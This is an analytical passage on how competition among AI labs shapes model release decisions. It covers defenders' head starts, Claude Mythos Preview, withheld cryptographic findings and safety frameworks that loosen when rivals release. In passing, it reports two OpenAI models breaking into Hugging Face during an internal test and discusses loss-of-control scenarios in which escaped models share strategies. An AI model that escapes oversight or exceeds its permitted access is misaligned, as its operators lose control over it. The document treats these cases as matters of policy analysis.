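| Kind of harm | What the total depends on | Closest rule | What a second, similar release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an informed expert | The best model the expert can get | Best-shot in availability | Little, unless the models complement each other |
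| Misuse by people with little skill | How many of them can find and use a model | Between best-shot and summation | The people who could not use the first model |
| Accidents | How many people use risky models, and how much | Summation | The accidents of its own additional users |
| Loss of control | Whether any model escapes control | Separate draws | Almost its whole probability, if the risks are small and independent |

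The permissive-lab argument is strongest for misuse by an informed expert. A skilled hacker follows the news, can run an open model, and will choose whichever works best. Once a good enough model is out, a second one with the same abilities changes little for this person.

Availability does not necessarily lead to harm, even when the users are experts. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes how Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, because GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and little seemed to have changed in the month after its release. A wave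 of serious software vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed in October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how people maintain software.

If the other steps of an attack are the main obstacle, the permissive lab's release and the cautious lab's restraint both matter less than the hacking scores suggest. This is a reason to doubt the size of the harm, but it doesn't show that the most permissive lab determines that size.

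Accidents are different because they happen to ordinary users who were not looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues' examples are bad health advice, harm to users' mental health and help with suicide. Suppose a model without certain safeguards seriously harms one in every 100,000 users a year. A permissive lab with 20 million users would have about 200 cases a year. If a rival with 500 million users removed safeguards that had been preventing such cases, it would add about 5,000. The permissive lab's earlier release does not excuse the rival's decision, because most of the rival's users were never exposed to the first model. The rival would add no new cases only among people who already used the permissive lab's model just as much.

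For accidents, the number of people using a lab's models matters more than how permissive the lab is compared with its rivals. The most permissive lab may account for a small share of accidents if few people use its models, and a popular lab can prevent many by keeping its safeguards, whatever its rivals do.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, is closer to a series of separate draws from a lottery. Williams and colleagues use the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and say that a second one could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes an event is

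1 − (1 − 0.01)² = 1.99%

With ten such models, the total risk is about 9.6%. The second lab adds almost as much risk as it would if the first had been careful. The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation makes the strong assumption that the models fail independently. If two models share a flaw that makes them fail in exactly the same circumstances, the second adds no risk and the total stays at 1%. But Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which could push the total above the sum of the separate risks.

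Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risk of losing control of it, because this can happen even when only the lab's own staff use the model. ORF Middle East notes that the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. Withholding does limit the number of places where the model runs. Once the weights are public, thousands of people can run it with whatever precautions they choose, and each of their systems may add a partly separate chance of losing control.

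## What one lab's restraint can still achieve

A lab that withholds a model delays public access only until another lab releases something similar. In the earlier example, labs A, B and C reach a capability in months 0, 4 and 7, so the public gets it in month 0 if nobody waits. If A alone waits 12 months, the public gets it in month 4, when B releases, and A's last eight months of waiting have no effect on that date. If A and B both wait 12 months, the date moves to month 7, when C releases. If C also waits, each month of its delay postpones access by another month, up to month 12, when A releases.

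B and C achieve nothing by waiting if A has already released. A lab that waits *d* months while its rivals release as soon as they can therefore postpones availability by

min(*d*, *L*) if it reaches the capability first, and 0 otherwise,

where *L* is its lead, the time until the next lab can release.

As more labs catch up, more of them have to wait for each extra month of delay. Until month 4 only A has to wait, so each month of delay takes one lab-month of waiting. It takes two from month 4 to month 7, and three after that. Delaying release until month 12 takes 4 + 6 + 15 = 25 lab-months, 15 of them in the last five months.

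A doesn't need to know its lead in advance. It can wait until B releases and then release on the same day, which gains the full four months. But A then gives up all the time it would have had the market to itself.

### What the time is worth

Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Suppose that each month a new model would do 10 units of harm through misuse and bring 12 units of benefit. If nobody prepares, a four-month delay leaves the world 8 units worse off. If defenders use the delay to cut the harm from 10 to 7 units a month for the two years after release, they prevent 72 units of harm, and the world ends up 64 units better off. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even for a model that does more good than harm. Restricted access improves the balance further, because vetted users get some of the benefit while everyone else waits.

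In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter that called this period "the defenders' window". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories expected AI-assisted attacks to become more frequent and more complicated within months, and wanted organisations to fix long-standing weaknesses first.

### Giving defenders the model first

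Security researchers have gained time in this way for years. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details after a deadline, usually 90 days with a possible 30-day extension. The maker gets time to write a patch, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. This works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves first, and if they need time to work out the flaw from the patch. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI is undermining both conditions, because anyone with a capable model can find the same flaws cheaply. They conclude that the lab that releases the model now controls the defenders' head start.

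Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which the lab commits to a choice first and the other players respond. The lab can release its new AI model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders a chosen number of weeks before the public.

A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. Each side attempts one step per round, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it. An attacker with a working exploit does damage every week, in proportion to the share of users who haven't installed a patch.

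Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards from the last week to find the expected damage for each possible head start. The lab then picks the head start that minimizes the sum of defenders' losses and its own losses from delay.

Their estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, show why the order of access matters. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a given flaw and then a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit, so the two steps take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table gives the same calculation for each side, with Opus 4.6 as the older model. It leaves out the attacker's option of working from the patch.

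| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 |
| Everyone at once | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 |
| Defenders, 2 weeks before attackers | Week 7.7 | Week 10.2 |
| Defenders, 12 weeks before attackers | Week 10.4 | Week 10.2 |
| Defenders, 24 weeks before attackers | Week 11.5 | Week 10.2 |

When nobody has the new model, the attacker finishes about a week and a half before the defender has a patch. When everyone has it, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles to three weeks. If the defender gets the model 24 weeks before the attacker, the patch comes out first on average.

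Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but that can't be the whole explanation. By their estimates for the much older GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch in about 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39. The newer models also improved more at building exploits than at writing and testing patches.

The full model, which includes the second route to an exploit, gives similar results. As the AI model that both sides share improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent, but the defender's losses stay at 13 to 14 units, where one unit is a week of attacks on users who are all unpatched. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start for defenders is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it cuts attack frequency by about a fifth and the defender's losses by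 3.48 units, while the lab loses 1.2 units from the delay. With a single flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates at random for four successive pairs of models, and giving defenders the newer model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials.

Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate the weekly probabilities from test results. The researchers lacked public data on the cost of delay, so they chose it themselves, and a higher cost shortens the best head start. The defender in the model can see how far the attacker has got, which real defenders usually can't. But the attacker cares only about damage, not expense, so the model probably overstates the harm.

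Landolt and colleagues make two further assumptions that bear directly on release policy. They assume that the lab counts the defender's losses as its own, but a commercial lab that counted only part of them would choose a shorter head start. They also assume that there is only one lab, and leave competition between labs to future work.

A permissive rival ends the defenders' head start early. If the lab plans to wait *W* weeks and a rival releases an equally capable model after *L* weeks, attackers get the capability after min(*W*, *L*) weeks. As the table shows, a rival two weeks behind removes nearly all of the protection, but one twelve weeks behind leaves attackers and defenders almost level. Giving defenders the model first therefore still makes sense for a lab with a lead of several months. For a lab with a two-week lead, the small gain in protection may not justify losing customers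 by waiting. Withholding the model from everyone becomes an even worse choice, because the rival's release will give attackers the capability before defenders have used the time to prepare.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something close to this policy in April 2026. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but limited access to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. One partner was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's account that an early version of the model found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 later that month. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22.

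Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate about whether Anthropic was holding back a dangerous model or building hype for an ordinary improvement. Mozilla's numbers support the first view, although its engineers also had more practice by the second round, so the model may not account for the whole increase. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs. But people could now find many more of them in a few weeks. Mozilla's Bobby Holley argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can finally find them all. If so, a head start does lasting good because attackers can't later exploit a flaw that Mozilla has already fixed, although new code will bring new flaws.

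How long the restriction's head start lasted depends on what counts as comparable access. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high as Anthropic's model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Mozilla had shipped its fixes only days earlier, which it could do because Anthropic had given it the model before the announcement. The useful head start was therefore longer than 16 days.

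OpenAI could monitor and ban GPT-5.5's users, so an attacker who wanted similar skills without supervision had to wait for open weights. GLM-5.2 was not yet good enough in June. GLM-5.3, available by mid-September, came close to Mythos Preview on the same index about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found as good as the newer Mythos 5, followed on 4 November, 211 days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction therefore kept this level of unsupervised hacking skill from the public for at most five to seven months, close to the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend. Uren called the debate about Mythos moot in June, before that period had ended.

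Many organisations did not benefit from the head start Anthropic gave its partners. October's wave of serious vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", included some in the software platform GitLab. Lambert cites a report that specialists responding to cyberattacks were struggling to keep up. Such a wave is partly good news, because defenders often find disclosed vulnerabilities first, and Lambert's best guess is that patching had sped up out of public view. But it also means that a lot of important software still had serious flaws six months after the head start began. Landolt and colleagues model a single defender who always gets the new AI model first, but thousands of smaller software makers did not get the early access that Mozilla had.

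Patches have also become riskier to publish. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, which is free to download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to get published patches to users faster, whatever the leading labs withhold next.

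### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Labs can also withhold what a model has discovered. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms from the public.

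Labs A and B in the example are in this situation. If either Anthropic or OpenAI had published, the other's silence would have protected nobody. Because both held back, the weaknesses will stay secret until a third party finds them. The companies acknowledged this risk, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Operators can use the time to replace the vulnerable systems. Post-quantum cryptography is a newer kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the US standards for it don't share the weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to it. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for faster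 adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Governments have set later deadlines. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order from June gives agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography, to convert their most important systems to post-quantum protection, and until 2035 to finish. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain still expects its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, although about 70% of British internet traffic is already protected. If other labs follow as quickly as they did after Mythos Preview, they could find the weaknesses years before those deadlines, but they may need longer because the companies used unreleased models.

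Two things limit what secrecy can protect. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Switching to new encryption doesn't protect those copies, so secrecy can at most delay their decryption. Every capable lab also learns from the announcement that there is something to find, which could shorten the search.

Secrecy has also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes rumours that spread in the absence of information, such as that RSA, a very common encryption method, was completely broken, or that banks were only days from being exposed. Outside cryptographers can't check or build on a result they haven't seen. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has provided some confirmation, calling the discovery new and valid.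 The centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.

Defenders can do more without the details here than in the Firefox case, where Mozilla couldn't fix a bug without knowing where it was. Post-quantum encryption already exists, so an organisation can switch to it without knowing what is wrong with its old encryption.

Anthropic has published cryptographic attacks when it judged that nobody could use them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. It withheld the details of its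 December findings, which affected algorithms in use.

### Imitation, example and exposed users

A lab's restraint can also slow rivals' efforts to catch up. Followers often learn from a leader by distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, but they can't do this with a model they can't query. The usual estimates of how far open models lag come mostly from periods when the leading models were on sale, so a fully withheld model might keep its lead for longer. For example, if lab B needed four months to catch up with lab A using A's answers and six months without them, withholding the model would give A six months before B caught up.

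The case of Mythos Preview doesn't suggest that withholding a model slows followers much by denying them something to imitate. Open models matched its hacking ability in five to seven months, about the same lag as before. That isn't a clean test, because followers could still query GPT-5.5 from April and Anthropic's own Fable 5 from June. Epoch AI devoted an April newsletter to whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up through distillation and talent. If distillation matters a great deal, a permissive rival undermines restraint in two ways, by making the capability available and by giving every other follower a model to imitate.

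A cautious lab may also set an example. In the months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI (Astra), Z.ai (GLM-5.3) and Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) each took precautions against the misuse of their models for hacking. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but each had other reasons. OpenAI had judged that Astra reached a "critical" level of cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure governments about their models.

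The three-lab example gives a rough estimate of how much A's restraint can achieve by influencing B. If A waits, persuading B to wait too delays availability from month 4 to month 7. If A's restraint makes B 20 percentage points more likely to wait, it adds 0.6 months of delay on average. That is small compared with the four months A gains by waiting alone, though the effect would be larger if A also influenced C, or decisions about the next generation of models.

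Safeguards benefit a lab's own users for as long as the lab keeps them, whether or not the lab is first, but the benefit shrinks if customers leave. If a tenth of the popular lab's users in the earlier accident example moved to a rival without such safeguards, the lab would prevent 4,500 accidents a year instead of 5,000.

### What restraint costs the lab

Gan's model of research speed also covers what a lone lab achieves and gives up by slowing down. Gan again starts with three racing labs that each put half of their computing power into capability research, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. He then holds one lab to a lower share and works out how the other two respond. The last column of the table gives the restrained lab's chance of winning commercial leadership, calculated from his formulas. That chance would be 33% if all three raced.

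| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit | Restrained lab's chance of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | About 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | About 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | About 19% |

A lone lab that slows almost to a halt lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. This is much less than a common rule achieves, but it doesn't depend on the lab being ahead, because Gan adds up the danger from all the labs. A lab that slows down therefore removes most of its own contribution, which accounts for most of the improvement, and the rivals' partial slowdown accounts for the rest. If the rivals had carried on at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%.

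Rivals won't always slow down when one lab holds back. They become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but each month of extra speed can also become worth more to them. With three labs, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize for leadership is more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times that stake, so rivals respond only when the restraint is large.

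Restraint weakens the lab's own position. Under the odds Gan assumes, a lab that falls a year behind two evenly matched rivals has its chance of leading drop from 33% to about 17%, and a lab that cuts its research to 0.06% loses nearly all of that chance.

Withholding a finished model should hurt a lab less than this, because its staff can still use the model to build the next one, as Anthropic does with its unreleased Model 2. But the lab loses sales that would have helped pay for the next model. It may also lose some influence over industry standards and government policy, an effect Gan's model doesn't include.

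These losses can also limit what the lab achieves by waiting next time. Suppose the sales A gives up delay its next model by five months. A then loses its four-month lead over B, B reaches the next capability first, and A can no longer postpone that capability by holding back. A cautious lab that wants to use its lead more than once has to keep its losses from each delay small enough to stay ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay applies when it is in the lead.

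## Safety policies that loosen when a competitor releases

A lab that expects to lose customers and influence by holding back can write exceptions into its own safety rules. Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, which lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they promise to have in place before releasing a model with those capabilities. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen published frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. Some of these allow a lab to relax its safeguards once a rival has a similar model with weaker ones.

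### Marginal risk and its baselines

The usual justification is that, once a competitor has released its model, the lab's own model would add little further risk. Labs often find this added, or marginal, risk easier to estimate than the total, or absolute, risk, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency reliably.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack in a given year is 1% without any AI, 4% with the models already released, and 4.2% after one more release. The new model adds 3.2 percentage points relative to a world without AI, but only 0.2 points relative to its competitors. Both figures are correct, and the absolute risk is 4.2% either way. Alaga and Chen (2025, cited by Williams and colleagues) put the problem into the title of a workshop paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*

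A lab can compare its model with what people could do before AI, the models of a particular past year, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. The first two baselines are fixed, but the competitor baseline rises with every risky release.

A single policy can take rivals' releases into account in one part and not in another. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Rivals' releases can't change that baseline, but they matter later, when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards on a High model must be.

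Other industries rarely use a competitor as the baseline. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Virus research is a closer parallel, since one more lab working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those labs are strictly regulated.

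### What the labs' policies allow

| Lab and date of the policy | What a rival does | What the lab may do, or promises to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develops or releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards | May lower the safeguards it requires for that capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Makes a similarly capable model publicly available with weaker security | May lower the level of security for its own weights |
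| Meta, February 2025 | Has a model that would make the same catastrophe possible | May treat its own model as below the critical threshold |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own required safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Has strong safety measures, or is far behind | Promises to delay its own most capable models if they are not safe enough |

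OpenAI's clause has the most explicit limits. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's model has the capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, which is a fair reading of what the clause permits but omits these conditions.

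Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it isn't lowering its requirements. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the baseline risk from other labs' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to this routine judgement, because OpenAI requires them only for lowering its requirements.

OpenAI may soon replace the clause. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as already under way. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking capabilities in *Path to Astra*. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*,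 for complying with Californian and European law, contains no competitor clause. Under that document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, whatever its rivals have done.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has come closest to writing the weakest-link rule into a policy. In the version of February 2025 it said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that line from the third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in September, but kept the reasoning. Some safeguards, it argued, protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". That is the weakest-link rule. In the sentence just before, it made the milder claim that the social value of these safeguards is "significantly reduced" if adoption is patchy. That is the weaker-link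 rule, under which a lone lab's safeguards still do some good. (Google DeepMind marked the announcement as updated in April 2026, so some of this wording may have changed.)

Meta's test depends on rivals more than any of these do. Meta considers a model critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two labs each build a model that could guide someone through making a weapon. Read literally, the definition makes neither model critical, because the catastrophe could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

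### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 involved both a fixed baseline and a moving one. OpenAI can't enforce its filters on a model after publishing the weights, so its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss themselves to find out how much harm others could do by altering it.

OpenAI researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they had it practise breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared the resulting model with other open and closed models.

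Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other labs' open models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI therefore did not need its competitor clause, which applies to models that have reached a threshold. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss had not reached one. The comparison with other open models supported the decision, but a lab with no competitors could have reached the same conclusion from the comparison with o3.

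The study was a more demanding test than trying the model as released, because an attacker would remove the model's refusals. But it covered only the training methods that OpenAI's researchers thought of in 2025, and people can alter published weights with methods developed later. The release also changed the baseline that other developers' models are compared with. Microsoft, for example, considers what a new model adds to "currently available open-weights models", which have included gpt-oss since August 2025.

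### How small increases add up

A slight increase over existing models may be harmless once, but the next lab can use the new model as its baseline. Suppose every lab considers it acceptable to release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already out. If the riskiest model starts at a level of 1, the next may be at 1.1, the one after that at 1.21, and the fifth at

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

Risk ends 61% higher, although no lab added more than 10%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. If the baseline were fixed, all five labs could release models with a risk of 1.1, but none could go higher.

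OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival also blocks this path. If every new model has to be safer than the riskiest one already out, the highest risk level never rises above 1. But the number of risky models still grows, which matters for some harms. In the table, a level of 1 means a 1% chance that a model causes a disaster. The table's figures hold if the models fail independently and the original model stays in use.

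| Rule that all five labs follow | Riskiest model after five releases | Chance that at least one of the six models causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model so far | 1.61 | 7.5% |
| Up to 10% riskier than the original model | 1.10 | 6.3% |
| 5% safer than the riskiest model so far | 1.00 | 5.6% |

Even under the safest rule in the table, the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 5.6%. Most of the increase comes from having six risky models instead of one, and a promise about how each model compares with a rival's doesn't address that. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could address it, depending on what the company counts as a meaningful increase, but OpenAI gives no figure.

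The promise also binds only the lab that makes it. If OpenAI were one of the five labs and the other four each added 10% to the previous level of risk, the riskiest model would end up 46% riskier than the starting point (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

Better safeguards on a more capable model can still leave more risk. Suppose a rival's model would do 100 units of harm without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 45% of that harm, leaving 55 units. A new model would do 130 units without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 50%, leaving 65. OpenAI again has to rely on its condition about overall risk to rule out such cases.

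### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It made one narrow exception based on a rival's behavior. In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if AI could help stop that actor, but only in consultation with governments.

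In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a small risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

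Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the current text, the company says it faces a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer carry out research on safety. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

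Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, its plans and recommendations are much the same, and it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer be able to show, among other things, that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

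The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could relax its strict safeguards only if it had evidence of a careless rival. Since 2026, its firmest promises to delay apply only if it has evidence that rivals are careful or far behind. Without that evidence, Anthropic uses its own judgement. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in version 3.4, effective from 8 July, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so even where the policy doesn't require it.

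Anthropic has added some reporting and approval requirements in exchange. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive needs explicit agreement from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to approve the report.

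### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains commitments whose content depends on what other labs do. They cover three scenarios, each of which fairly closely matches a result from the theory.

Anthropic promises that if it is in the lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. A lone lab can postpone availability only by the length of its lead, so Anthropic is promising to wait for roughly as long as waiting makes a difference. The wait is somewhat shorter than the full lead because it ends once the lead is no longer significant. If lab A is four months ahead of lab B and stops waiting when its lead is down to one month, it releases after three months and gives up a month of possible delay. Anthropic also needs clear evidence that no competitor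 will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to obtain while rivals keep their best models internal.

Anthropic has committed to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures if all relevant competitors have strong ones, and to delay until it can. A player in an assurance game behaves the same way, holding back as long as the others do. But the commitment no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If there are five competitors and each is independently 90% likely to have strong measures, the chance that all five have them is only 59%. Two labs that made this same promise could also both remain careless without breaking it, because neither would have a careful rival to match.

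The remaining promise covers safeguards that reduce the risks significantly more than Anthropic's own. If a competitor has one and Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release to do so. In the weakest-link models, the player with the highest costs limits protection for everyone, so spreading an inexpensive safeguard can raise the level even if the players don't trust each other's intentions. This promise is the least demanding of the three, but probably the easiest to trigger, since it takes only one competitor with a suitable safeguard.

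The two promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Hacking skill alone does not qualify a model, so when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for that reason, it was using the discretion the policy leaves it to be careful.

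### Whether a rival's release is a good reason to loosen

The case for these clauses is strongest when restraint has no effect. Once a rival has published an equally capable model, a cautious lab can no longer delay when that capability becomes available, but its safeguards may still take substantial resources. OpenAI, for example, estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. A lab that commits such resources for no benefit may fall behind less careful competitors and lose the influence to make their models safer.

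The argument is weaker for the pace of development. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stopped its capability research made a catastrophe less likely even though its rivals kept racing. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe holds only if losing the lab's influence adds more risk than the pause removes. Nobody has measured that influence, and a lab deciding whether to pause profits from concluding that it is large. Williams and colleagues add that caution can help a lab commercially, since customers and skilled staff may prefer a lab they trust.

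Loosening a policy also makes a lab's future promises less believable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. According to this account, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic had never promised to leave the policy unchanged, and a lab does less damage by openly abandoning a promise it can't keep than by quietly breaking it. But other labs use such promises to predict what a competitor will do. Even in an assurance game, where each lab would prefer to hold back if its rival did too, holding back makes sense only if a lab is fairly confident that its rival will do the same. It has less reason to be confident if the rival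 drops commitments under competitive pressure.

Labs also struggle to establish that a rival is less careful. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and that it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them all. OpenAI recently suggested basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

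Errors are especially likely because a lab needs to find only one careless rival to justify lowering its safeguards. Suppose five rivals all have adequate safeguards, and a lab has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each of them inadequate. If the errors are independent, the lab will judge at least one rival careless 41% of the time. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that here a single lab makes several judgements and acts on the most alarming one. Once a lab has mistakenly lowered its safeguards, other labs that examine it will correctly find a careless rival and may lower theirs. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, which would expose the decision to criticism but also alert every competitor with a similar clause that the condition had been met.

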